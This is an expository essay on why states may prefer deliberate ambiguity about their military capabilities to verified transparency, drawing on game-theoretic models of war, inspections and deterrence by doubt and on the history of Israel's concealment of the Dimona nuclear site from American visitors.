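# Deliberate ambiguity about capabilities, and why states and AI developers may prefer it to verified transparency

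## What deliberate ambiguity about capabilities means

Deliberate ambiguity about capabilities is a policy of leaving others unsure of one's strength when one could show it. The best-known cases involve nuclear weapons, but a government can be ambiguous about any source of strength that a rival would like to measure. Some states that could prove how strong they are decline to do so, which is puzzling because uncertainty about strength is also one of the standard explanations of war. If two countries can end up at war because one misjudges the other, a check that both trust would seem to prevent it.

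### How hidden strength can lead to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen when fighting harms both sides. Both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or influence the war produces, because they would have avoided that harm. He illustrates this with two parties who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and any split between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight would. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b to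 war.

That range can vanish when the two sides disagree about p. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both sides $80. Two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so on Fearon's account the disagreement has to come from private information, which is something one side knows about its forces or plans that the other does not. Both would gain by pooling what they know, which leaves the question of what stops them.

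Fearon argues that states want to avoid war but also want a good deal. A weak state can gain by exaggerating its strength. A strong state may prefer to hide its capabilities if revealing them would leave it open to attack or spoil its chance of a successful first strike. Each side knows the other has these motives, so it discounts what the other says. In Fearon's model, one state can make a costless announcement about its strength or resolve before its rival decides how much to demand. As long as the rival does not choose its demands at random, the announcement has no effect, because the first state, whether weak or strong, would say whatever brought the smallest demand. Costly actions such as mobilising troops are more believable because a weaker state would hesitate to copy them, but they can cause the war both sides hoped to avoid.

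Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their forces would almost certainly win, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew far more about its own recently reformed army, which had seen little fighting. Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing that its soldiers were good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it meant to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon thought it plausible that concealment explains some disagreements about power, but wrote that the theory had not been worked out.

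Fearon's argument also explains less about any particular war than it may seem to. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, objects that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute ended in fighting is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. By this reasoning, a state that keeps its rival guessing accepts a risk of war without choosing war, and it may think the risk worth running.

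### Inspections, threats and preventive attacks

Verification means checking a claim about capabilities or conduct in a way that the other side can trust. In the most familiar form, inspection, people whom the other side accepts, often from an international body, visit a site, count and measure what they find, and report. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state's arming, unlike its resolve, is not inherently hard to observe. A government can show that it is keeping to a limit by giving the other side enough access to its territory. It can also permit overflights or hand over reports. Without such cooperation, the rival has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellite pictures. Inspection addresses the disbelief in Fearon's model because the rival no longer has to take the government's word.

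How the rival responds to the answer depends largely on two kinds of calculation, the first of which concerns deterrence. A deterrent threat is a warning that an attacker will lose more than it gains. In its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021*, for example, the UK government promised to keep the ability to "impose costs on an adversary that would far outweigh the benefits". Such a threat depends on the defender having the means to carry it out and being willing to use them, and an attacker may be unsure of either.

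The other calculation concerns preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a recent example, judging by its stated aim. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that President Trump insisted the war's purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

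Fearon explains preventive war by what he calls a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate once it has grown strong. Suppose, for illustration, that the $100 is at stake every year, the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. All the years together are then worth $1,000 today. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 40 percent chance from next year, and a war would cost it $200. Fighting now is therefore worth $500 to it (70 percent of $1,000, less $200). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the full $100 this year. From next year, its stronger rival need only leave it as much as it could get by fighting then, which is $200 (40 percent of $1,000, less $200), or $180 in today's money. The declining state attacks because peace is worth at most $280 to it, less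 than the $500 it expects from fighting now.

Both sides in this example judge each other correctly. Fearon stresses that preventive war happens even though the two sides agree about their relative power, and partly because they agree. An inspection can therefore remove misjudgment as a cause of war but leave the motive for preventive war unchanged, or even strengthen it by confirming that the rival is growing stronger. This alone gives a growing power a motive to hide its growth.

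Advanced AI raises the question again because a state or company might quickly gain strength from it while outsiders see little of what its newest systems can do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the period before one state builds an AI far more capable than people, and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

### Secrecy, bluff and vagueness about intentions

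Under deliberate ambiguity, a rival knows there is a question about a capability but cannot get the answer, whereas ordinary secrecy works best when the rival does not know there is a question to ask. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long describe a trade-off in peacetime competition between signalling a secret capability for political advantage and concealing it so that it will work in war. An adversary who has never heard of a weapon cannot fear it. Such adversaries, they write, stay "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Deliberate ambiguity is an attempt to get some of the political effect of signalling without revealing the details.

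Unlike a bluff, which is a false claim, ambiguity requires no claim at all, so a government can keep it up for decades without lying. The rival also has to treat the two differently. It can ignore a boast that nobody can check, as in Fearon's model, but when a state refuses an available check, the rival has to decide what the refusal means. It may conclude that the state has nothing, or that it has a great deal and wants to avoid the trouble that admitting it would cause.

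Vagueness about intentions is harder to separate from ambiguity about capabilities, because governments often practise both at once. Intentions include whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, and capabilities include how many missiles it could use if it did. In a single paragraph of its 2021 review, the UK government said it would stay "deliberately ambiguous" about when, how and at what scale it might use nuclear weapons, and extended the policy to the numbers of warheads and missiles it has ready for use.

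Inspectors can resolve ambiguity about capabilities in a way they cannot resolve ambiguity about intentions. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) distinguishes hard information, which inspectors can verify, from soft information, which they cannot. In its model, whether a country has advanced weapons is hard information, while whether its ruler would pass them to terrorists is soft. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of nuclear threats, leaders may not know themselves what they intend to do, in which case even a cooperative government would have no settled intention to show inspectors.

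Deliberate ambiguity also excludes cases where the holder of a capability does not know whether it works. A general who does not know whether a new weapon will work leaves the enemy uncertain, but he is not withholding an answer.

### What a state can leave unclear

A state may hide whether a capability exists at all. Israel is the standard example. The scholar Avner Cohen writes that it has never acknowledged its nuclear status, and that this kind of ambiguity, maintained through years of official silence, is called opacity. A state may also hide only what a visible weapon carries. In *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict*, Mahnken and Evans (2019) describe Russian Iskander-M missiles in Kaliningrad, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so outsiders who can see the missiles still do not know whether they are nuclear-armed.

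A state may instead admit that it has a capability but hide its extent. In March 2026, for example, President Macron announced that France would no longer disclose the size of its nuclear arsenal (A News, *Macron orders increase in nuclear warheads*, 2026).

Deliberate ambiguity may also leave unclear how well a capability works. In 1904, Russia knew that Japan had an army but misjudged how well it would perform against Russia's own.

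Performance is much harder to prove than existence or quantity. Inspectors can find a warhead or count launchers, but the quality of training, planning and command shows mainly in use. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as observable given access, and the balance of power as inherently hard to observe. Fearon suggests that a state may sometimes fight to show how strong it is because it has no other credible way to do so. For performance, then, "when one could show them" covers only what the holder knows and could demonstrate, for instance by a test or an exercise in front of observers. Japan's leaders knew things about their army that Russia did not, but they could not have shown anyone who would win, because they themselves put the odds at about even.

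### Two reasons for turning inspectors away

A state may refuse verification because it benefits from its rival's uncertainty, or because the inspection would expose other secrets. The two kinds of refusal look the same from outside but call for different remedies.

A state may refuse inspection to protect other secrets or to keep a rival unsure whether it has a weapon. A hypothetical inspector who truthfully reveals whether the state has the weapon, and nothing else, would help distinguish these motives. A state worried only about its other secrets should welcome this inspector, provided it doesn't mind the rival knowing the answer, but a state that benefits from the rival's doubt should refuse.

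Baliga and Sjöström model almost exactly such an inspector. They assume that inspections are perfectly reliable, cost very little and reveal only whether a small country is armed. Refusing inspection can still be rational. An unarmed country that lets the inspectors in loses "deterrence by doubt", which discourages an attacker who cannot rule out that the target is well armed. An armed country may also refuse, since revealing its weapons could persuade the big power that it faces a dangerous ruler and had better attack. Because both kinds of country may refuse, refusal doesn't reveal whether a country is armed. It would expose the unarmed countries if every armed one had reason to prove that it had weapons.

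A state can also use doubt about its capabilities to win concessions. Mahnken and Evans note that North Korea and Iran each drew concessions from foreign governments that wanted more insight into their nuclear programmes and limits on them. A state in that position may refuse inspection now because it hopes for larger concessions later.

Coe and Vaynman emphasize the other reason. They argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring close enough to show compliance may also reveal facts that help the monitoring side in a conflict, such as how best to attack a base its inspectors have visited. Baliga and Sjöström present Saddam Hussein's Iraq as keeping its enemies in doubt, whereas Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would exploit inspections to overthrow the regime.

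Lists of motives for secrecy tend not to separate the two reasons. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues observe that no nuclear-armed state has chosen full transparency. They mention that a weak country only loses by revealing its weakness, and that revealing the locations of submarines and mobile launchers would undermine a country's ability to strike back. The weak country needs others to remain unsure how strong it is, while the country with submarines might be willing to disclose how many it has, as long as nobody learns where they are.

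Iran's present refusal shows how hard it can be to tell which reason applies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. In November 2026, Iran said that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, and that information about its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited" (*Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Business Times reports that military action had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran thought a US reward of $20 million for information might tempt inspectors into spying.

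Iran says it is worried about what else inspections would reveal, which is easy to believe after two rounds of strikes. But the IAEA cannot confirm the whereabouts of 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and this also leaves Iran's enemies guessing. A government that valued that uncertainty would have good reason to cite spying instead. The only plant the IAEA has inspected since June 2025 is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian low-enriched uranium. Inspections there do Iran little harm under either motive, so they don't show why it keeps inspectors out of its other sites.

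## How doubt about weapons can deter an attack

An attacker who does not know whether a target is armed must weigh the gain from attacking an unarmed target, B, against the loss from attacking an armed one, L. If the target is armed with probability p, an attack is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10 percent, and an attacker who thinks the probability is higher than that should not attack.

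Suppose 100 states look the same from outside and 20 of them are armed. An attacker has a 20 percent chance of meeting weapons in any of them and would lose 1 on average (0.8 × 1, less 0.2 × 9), so it attacks none, and 20 arsenals protect 100 states. If every state had to show what it had, the attacker would avoid the armed 20 and attack the other 80. Ambiguity works much less well when only 5 of the 100 are armed. The chance of meeting weapons is then 5 percent and an attack gains 0.5 on average, so all 100 states are open to attack, including the five armed ones, which could have deterred the attacker by showing their weapons.

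The more an attacker would lose by guessing wrong, the less doubt a target needs to create. If the loss were 99 instead of 9, a one in a hundred chance that the target is armed would be enough to deter an attack, whereas with a loss of 1 the chance would have to be one half. The same doubt therefore deters more when it concerns nuclear weapons than when it concerns conventional forces, because an attacker that misjudges conventional forces can often survive with modest losses.

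To be deterred, the attacker must also believe that the target would use its weapons. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) applies the same threshold to an alliance that votes on whether to retaliate, where the chance of retaliation must exceed the threshold. That chance is the probability that the target is armed multiplied by the probability that it would retaliate if armed. If an attacker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a target is armed, and a 40 percent chance that an armed target would retaliate, the chance of retaliation is only 8 percent. The attack is then worth making, although a 20 percent chance of retaliation would have deterred it.

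Alliances usually try to deter openly. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes NATO guidance that exercises help by communicating the alliance's "capability, readiness and resolve to potential adversaries". Openness suits NATO because it has forces worth showing. A state without such forces can gain from doubt, but only if enough of the states that a potential attacker can't distinguish from it are armed.

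### Why silence tends to break down

The 80 unarmed states in the first example depend on the 20 armed ones staying silent about their weapons. But attackers differ, and a bold one might accept a 20 percent risk, so an armed state would be a little safer if it showed its weapons. Each one that does so lowers the armed share of the states still silent. After 11 have shown their weapons, 9 of the remaining 89 states are armed, which is just over 10 percent. After the twelfth, it is 8 of 88, or 9 percent, and the original attacker also finds the silent states worth attacking. The last eight armed states then have an urgent reason to show their weapons, and once they do, attackers can tell that the other 80 are unarmed.

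Sobel (1992), in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies*, described this effect for two countries in an arms race. In his example, an attack succeeds if the attacker has more weapons than its victim, and a failed attack does the attacker great harm. As long as neither side knows what the other has, both may decide not to risk attacking. But if each can prove the size of its arsenal, a country with a large stock will want to do so to discourage attack. Silence then suggests a small stock and makes an attack more likely, so both end up disclosing fully. Once both arsenals are known, one country attacks in almost all circumstances. Sobel concludes that disclosure leaves both countries worse off, judged before either knows how strong it will be.

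Deterrence by doubt can break down even if nobody imposes inspections. If strong states can prove their strength when they want to, their rivals will take silence for weakness. Doubt can keep deterring attacks only if armed states, like unarmed ones, have some reason to stay silent.

### A game with perfect inspectors

Baliga and Sjöström supply such a reason. They also let the weaker side choose whether to arm, whereas Sobel took arsenals as given. Their game has two players, a big power that everyone knows to have advanced weapons and a small country that starts without them. It runs in five steps:

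1. Each side privately learns what type of player it is.
2. The big power may send a message, which costs nothing and does not bind it.
3. The small country decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and only the small country learns whether it has.
4. The small country admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes and report publicly whether it is armed.
5. The big power attacks or holds back.

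The big power's type depends on what it would gain from an attack. A dove would lose by attacking even an unarmed country. A hawk would attack whether or not the country was armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed country but leave an armed one alone, unless it had special reason to think the armed country dangerous. Only the opportunist has a use for an inspection report, because doves and hawks would act the same way regardless of its findings.

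The small country is probably "normal", but there is a small chance that it is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning that its leader wants different things, not that he is irrational. He might, for example, pass weapons to terrorists. A crazy leader values having weapons in peacetime more than a normal one does, and the big power suffers far more if he gets them. Inspectors cannot tell the two kinds of leader apart. In this model, an attack removes the danger completely.

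An equilibrium in such a game is a combination of strategies and beliefs from which neither side wants to depart. This game has one equilibrium with full disclosure, another with full ambiguity, and, for some values of the costs and probabilities, a third in which inspections happen only on demand.

Under full disclosure, the small country admits inspectors whenever it is armed, so refusing them reveals that it is unarmed. Hawks attack in any case, and opportunists attack if they learn that the country is unarmed. Because being unarmed is so dangerous, both normal and crazy countries invest in weapons.

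Under full ambiguity, the small country always refuses inspection. A crazy leader still invests in weapons every time, but a normal one may do so only some of the time, because the big power cannot tell whether the country is armed and some opportunists hold back from attacking. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) point out an apparent flaw in this arrangement. If doubt protects an unarmed country, the country has no reason to pay for weapons, so nobody should believe that it has them.

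Baliga and Sjöström argue that doubt protects a country only partly. If normal countries never armed, more types of big power would attack, and arming would become worthwhile again. If they always armed, fewer types would attack (as long as weapons are expensive enough), and arming would no longer be worth the expense. At some level of risk between these extremes, a normal country is indifferent between arming and not arming, and its behaviour is hard to predict. Baliga and Sjöström note that secrecy about a country's cost of arming is enough to create this unpredictability without any leader choosing at random, since countries that can arm cheaply will do so and outsiders will not know which ones they are. Doubt about any one country therefore depends on some countries really having weapons.

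### Why an armed country may not reveal its weapons

On Sobel's reasoning, an armed country should still want to reveal its weapons. In the full ambiguity equilibrium no country ever does, so if one did, the big power would have to interpret the move by asking which kind of leader gains most from it. A country that avoids an attack by revealing its weapons gets to keep them in peace. That is worth more to a crazy leader than to a normal one, so the big power should suspect that the leader is crazy. Game theorists call this rule Condition D1, which the glossary in *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as a requirement that beliefs after an unexpected move rest on the types with most to gain from making it.

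A big power is more willing to attack a country if it is convinced that the country has weapons and a crazy leader than if the country has no weapons. The armed country therefore keeps quiet about its weapons, which helps protect unarmed countries because the big power can't be sure that a silent country is unarmed.

Revealing weapons is harmless under full disclosure, because every armed country does it, normal or crazy, and the big power learns nothing about the leader from it. What the big power infers from a revealed weapon depends on which countries it expects to reveal theirs, and nothing in the model determines which custom takes hold. Where ambiguity is the custom, a normal country that would prefer disclosure cannot bring it about alone, because the big power would take it for a crazy one.

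Baliga and Sjöström also offer a simpler possibility, which may seem less far-fetched than a threatened government reasoning about who gains most from an unexpected disclosure. Some big powers might have no wish to attack an unarmed country but find an armed one too dangerous to leave alone, even if they have only ordinary suspicions about its leader. An armed country facing such a "tough dove" has good reason to hide its weapons, whatever others would infer from their disclosure. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice minister who gave visiting American scientists much the same reason for secrecy, telling them that if they went home and said the North already had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it. His remark fits this simpler explanation at least as well as the one based on what disclosure reveals.

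It is harder to say how much of this applies to Israel, which Baliga and Sjöström cite as an armed state that may be avoiding sanctions or an arms race. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog post about a seminar where Sjöström presented the model, describes attackers who would strike only reluctantly and if they thought it necessary. The blogger could not see who these attackers would be in Israel's case. The doubt seems fair. Avoiding sanctions or a regional arms race is a good reason for silence, but the armed country in the model stays quiet because it fears attack.

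### How promised inspections can increase arming

Suppose the big power could insist on inspections. It would like to promise not to attack if the inspectors find no weapons, but the small country could not trust an opportunist to keep that promise, because an opportunist would want to attack once it knew the country was unarmed. A country that expects inspectors therefore has more reason to have weapons by the time they arrive.

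The big power cannot credibly promise not to attack a small country that it knows is unarmed. Fearon used the same kind of commitment problem to explain preventive war, but here the stronger side is the one whose future conduct nobody can guarantee. Baliga and Sjöström observe that by doing without inspections, the big power in effect commits itself not to attack unarmed countries. In their model, at least some opportunists hold back when they do not know what weapons the country has.

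Ambiguity also deprives the attacker of information. In the example of the 100 states, where the number of arsenals was fixed, the attacker could only gain from inspections. With 20 states armed, they would raise its total gain from 0 to 80. When states can respond to inspections by arming, the attacker has to weigh that gain against the extra weapons, and the result depends on its type. Doves and hawks have no use for the information, so they never prefer full disclosure to full ambiguity, and they prefer ambiguity whenever it reduces arming. Opportunists may prefer either.

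In the third equilibrium, which Baliga and Sjöström call mixed inspections, the big power sends either a conciliatory message or a tough one that amounts to a demand for inspections. After a tough message, the small country invests in weapons and admits the inspectors if the investment succeeds. After a conciliatory message, a normal small country invests less often and keeps the inspectors out. Opportunists, who fall between doves and hawks, send the tough message because they want to know whether an attack would be safe. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message to discourage arming, but hawks intend to attack anyway and want to face fewer weapons.

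If hawks are common compared with doves, a friendly message reassures no one and the equilibrium breaks down. Baliga and Sjöström think hawks would be rare in nuclear cases, since few governments would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to share its weapons with terrorists. Where the equilibrium exists, every type of big power finds it at least as good as full disclosure, because any type could get the same result as disclosure by sending the tough message. The small country may prefer full disclosure, since opportunists who do not know it is armed can still attack it.

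### A worked case

Baliga and Sjöström state their results in algebra, so the numbers below are illustrative and not theirs, but they follow the paper's notation and rules. The big power's gain from attacking, a, is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 1. It loses c = 1 if its attack meets weapons. The small country has a 10 percent chance of being crazy. If the big power leaves the small country's weapons in place, they do harm of 3 if the country is crazy and 0.4 if it is normal. Investment in weapons succeeds 80 percent of the time. The small country loses 1.1 if it is attacked unarmed and 0.1 if it is attacked armed. Investing costs 0.464, which gives a normalised cost, κ, of 0.58 (the cost of investing, divided by the chance of success and by the loss that weapons prevent). Inspections cost almost nothing.

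An armed country of unknown type does average harm of 0.66 (10 percent of 3, plus 90 percent of 0.4). The big power's payoff is a − 1 if it attacks and −0.66 if it doesn't, so it attacks if a is above 0.34. The 44 percent of big powers above that threshold are hawks, the 33 percent with a below zero are doves, and the remaining 23 percent are opportunists.

Under full disclosure, every small country invests in weapons, and 80 percent end up armed. Big powers attack 44 percent of armed countries and 67 percent of unarmed ones, or 49 percent overall. A normal country invests because its total expected loss is 0.646 if it does and 0.733 if it does not. The first figure combines the 0.464 that investing costs with an expected loss of 0.182 from attacks, and the second is 67 percent of 1.1.

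Under full ambiguity, the chance of attack must settle at the level where a normal country is indifferent between investing and not investing. Investing costs 0.464 and prevents a loss of 1 if the investment succeeds and an attack comes. With an 80 percent chance of success, the cost equals the expected benefit when the chance of attack is 58 percent, the same figure as κ. For 58 percent of big powers to attack, the type that is indifferent between attacking and holding back must be the one with a = 0.13. This type is indifferent when 56 percent of countries are armed, which happens when normal countries invest about two times in three. Its payoff from attacking is then 0.13 − 0.563 = −0.433, the same as its payoff from holding back.

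If an armed country revealed its weapons instead of staying silent, the big power would conclude that the country's leader was crazy. It would then expect to lose 3 by leaving his weapons alone and at most 1.5 by attacking. Every type of big power would therefore attack, even the most dovish, raising the country's risk of being attacked from 58 percent to 100 percent.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
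|---|---|---|
| Small country is armed | 80% | 56% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 44% | 58% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 67% | 58% |
| Chance of attack overall | 49% | 58% |
| Result for a dove | −0.528 | −0.433 |
| Result for the opportunist with a = 0.13 | −0.502 | −0.433 |
| Result for the strongest hawk (a = 1) | 0.200 | 0.437 |
| Result for a normal small country | −0.646 | −0.638 |

There is more fighting under ambiguity, but every type of big power prefers it because fewer of the countries it faces have weapons. This is true even of the opportunist, which has the most to learn from an inspection. The normal small country also prefers ambiguity. It can spend nothing on weapons and expect to lose 0.638 from attacks, slightly less than the 0.646 it would lose from arming and attacks combined under disclosure.

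The small country's advantage from ambiguity is tiny, and crazy leaders may not share it. A crazy leader enjoys having weapons in peacetime, and ambiguity exposes armed countries to more attacks, so with these numbers he prefers ambiguity only if that enjoyment is worth less than about 0.07. The case also does not show that ambiguity keeps the peace, because the gain everyone shares comes from the drop in arming. Doubt lowers an unarmed country's risk of attack from 67 to 58 percent, but it raises an armed country's risk by more, since some opportunists attack countries they would have avoided if they had known the truth.

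### When the result fails

Ambiguity cannot reduce arming if weapons are already too expensive for a normal country to want them, which happens in the worked example once κ rises above about 0.63. A normal country would then stay unarmed even if it could not hide that it had no weapons, so the big power would gain nothing by letting it keep this hidden. Baliga and Sjöström accept that the usual argument for inspections is correct under these conditions.

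The result also fails if weapons are very cheap. If κ falls below about 0.53, ambiguity no longer reduces arming enough to compensate opportunists for the information they lose, and some of them would prefer disclosure. Below about 0.49, every normal country invests under ambiguity too, so doubt prevents no arming. In this example, every type of big power therefore prefers ambiguity only when κ is between 0.53 and 0.63. Other assumptions would move or widen this range, but the result clearly depends on weapons being expensive but affordable.

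The third equilibrium cannot occur here, because it would require κ to be both below 0.53 and above 0.57. It depends on opportunists wanting inspections, which they do only if κ is below 0.53. It also depends on a conciliatory message reassuring a normal country enough to keep it from arming. Because hawks outnumber doves by 44 to 33, that happens only if κ is above 0.57.

The big power must also fear the crazy leader enough. If his weapons did it less harm than attacking them would, showing weapons would always make an attack less likely. Armed countries would then show theirs, the big power would infer that silent countries were unarmed, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium, as in Sobel's example. So the unarmed country is protected partly because there are leaders whom the big power fears more when they are armed.

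A state may also reveal its weapons to gain prestige, since weapons bring prestige only if people know about them. Baliga and Sjöström leave such benefits out of their model, but they acknowledge that if these benefits mattered enough, armed countries would reveal themselves and ambiguity would end.

The model also treats arming as a single step, whereas real weapons programmes take several. Baliga and Sjöström mention that a country partway through may be a tempting target, although it might be safe once it had finished. Doubt about a programme's progress could therefore hasten an attack instead of deterring it. They left that problem to later work, along with the case of several big powers facing the same small country with different aims.

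### Choosing inspections in advance

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the small country decides whether to admit inspectors after it has tried to arm. Most governments decided much earlier, when they joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which requires members to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear facilities. In 2012, Benson and Wen counted 190 countries that had joined since 1970 and four outside the treaty (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). They ask why nearly all countries give up ambiguity if it is so useful.

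One study compares two games that differ only in whether a powerful state can see that a weaker one has armed. The weaker country is either "motivated", valuing nuclear weapons for their own sake, or "normal", wanting them only in case of war. The powerful state does not worry about weapons in a normal country's hands. It can attack, do nothing, or pay the weaker country to disarm verifiably. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010), which used an earlier version of the model without inspections, found that the powerful state offered payments only when it could not predict whether the other country had armed.

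The two games lead to different results depending on how worried the powerful state is and how much a motivated country values its weapons. Benson and Wen divide the possibilities into six regions, and deterrence by doubt appears in only one of them. To see how it works there, suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that one country in five is motivated and only motivated countries arm. The powerful state loses 0.5 by attacking an armed country and 0.1 by attacking an unarmed one, and would suffer harm of 0.7 from a motivated country's weapons. If it cannot see who is armed, it would lose 0.18 on average by attacking and remove expected harm of only 0.14, so it holds back. Inspections that reveal who is armed make an attack more likely, because the state then knows that an armed country is motivated, and it would rather lose 0.5 by attacking than suffer 0.7.

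In three of the six regions, inspections can be better for everyone and ambiguity never is. The reverse is true in one region, and in the remaining two, which is better depends on how useful weapons would be in war. Benson and Wen conclude that inspections benefit everyone in more situations than ambiguity does. But the number of regions does not show how often each one occurs, and they offer only a rough argument about that. They think most countries would gain little from nuclear weapons in peace or in war, and that such countries do well to accept inspections, especially if somebody pays them to.

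Benson and Wen disagree with Baliga and Sjöström largely because the two pairs make different assumptions about the powerful state. In Benson and Wen's games, that state gains nothing by attacking an unarmed country, so a country that proves it has no weapons is safe. The same proof would encourage Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist to attack. Benson and Wen leave out this kind of attacker, which deterrence by doubt is mainly supposed to stop, and this helps explain why they seldom find a use for such deterrence.

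In Benson and Wen's one favourable region, ambiguity leaves everyone at least as well off only if weapons are so useful in war that an armed country gains from being attacked, even after paying for them. This is an odd condition, and Baliga and Sjöström rule it out by assuming that weapons never fully make up for the damage of an attack. Benson and Wen acknowledge that their conditions probably exclude many real cases. Their best example is India before its 1998 nuclear tests ended the ambiguity. India had hostile nuclear neighbours and enough stockpiled material to build weapons cheaply, and the United States did not press it to clarify what it had. But they also think India wanted weapons mostly for status, which a country cannot get from weapons it keeps hidden.

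Benson and Wen's findings on payments are harder to dismiss. In their games, a country is never more likely to receive a payment under ambiguity than under inspections, whereas Mahnken and Evans credited North Korea and Iran with using doubt to win concessions. A country pays more readily when it can check what it is paying for. NPT members do receive benefits in return for accepting inspections, including help with civilian nuclear technology, on which the IAEA spent $114 million across 890 projects in 2010.

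On this account, the countries with the most reason to refuse are those that want weapons for their own sake and would be in danger if others saw them arming. Benson and Wen put North Korea in this group, since offers of aid in 1994 and between 2003 and 2007 did not persuade it to give up its programme. They add that a country can avoid the choice by joining the treaty and then obstructing the inspectors, as they think Iraq did under Saddam Hussein.

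## Nuclear opacity: hiding whether an arsenal exists and how large it is

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but its enemies have mostly thought they knew, and foreign governments have treated it as a nuclear power for decades. Its silence therefore cannot do much to maintain the uncertainty described in the models of deterrence by doubt, where the attacker does not know whether its target is armed. The silence does spare other governments from having to react.

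Suppose a president is 90 percent sure that a neighbouring country has nuclear weapons. As long as the neighbour says nothing, he can tell his generals and voters that nobody knows. If the neighbour announces its weapons, he learns very little, but he can no longer claim ignorance, and doing nothing starts to look like acceptance. He may feel he has to build weapons too, or ask a larger power for protection. The neighbour's allies face a similar problem if they have promised to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Silence helps only if these governments would rather not react, because one that wants a confrontation can act on its suspicions.

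### The visits to Dimona

Israel at first denied having a weapons programme, and only later settled on saying nothing. In 1957 it made a confidential agreement with France that led to the nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that very few people in either country knew the plans included a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. A reactor alone could have been for research or electricity, but the separation plant would give Israel material for bombs.

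American diplomats first heard about Dimona in the summer of 1960 from an American company official in Tel Aviv, according to the National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. That December, a committee of US intelligence agencies wrote that the project included a separation plant. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, meanwhile, told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was a research reactor to serve industry, agriculture, health and science. Despite the committee's finding, later American estimates, until at least 1967, assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build a separation plant. Cohen and Burr say it is a mystery why the earlier finding disappeared, unless only a few officials ever saw it.

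An American team visited in May 1961 and heard much the same story. In 1963 President Kennedy demanded regular visits. Letters published by the National Security Archive show that he warned Israel that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about the reactor. Israel gave in, and American teams made seven more visits by 1969.

Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for them. They concealed the underground plant, disguised other parts of the site and told the visitors that Israel was training its scientists in peaceful nuclear work. In 1965 the director said that the used fuel would probably go back to France. Israel never sent any back, and instead extracted the plutonium from it every six months. The visitors' conclusions fell further behind events each year, as Cohen and Burr's account makes clear:

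| Year | What Israel did | What the American visitors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Completed the separation plant | A weapons programme was not possible in the near term |
| 1966 | Began producing weapons-grade plutonium | There was a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since January 1965 |
| 1967 | Assembled two or three nuclear devices just before the Six-Day War | Dimona had no separation plant, finished or unfinished |

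Some Americans doubted the story. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Israel in January 1965 and told US diplomats he was convinced it was already building nuclear weapons (Cohen and Burr 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*). In March 1967, the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Dimona had a complete or nearly complete separation plant and that Israel could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks. The bureau's head doubted the timing but wanted the next team of visitors to investigate the claim. The team went six weeks later and found no evidence for it. It is still unclear whether anyone had told them about the claim.

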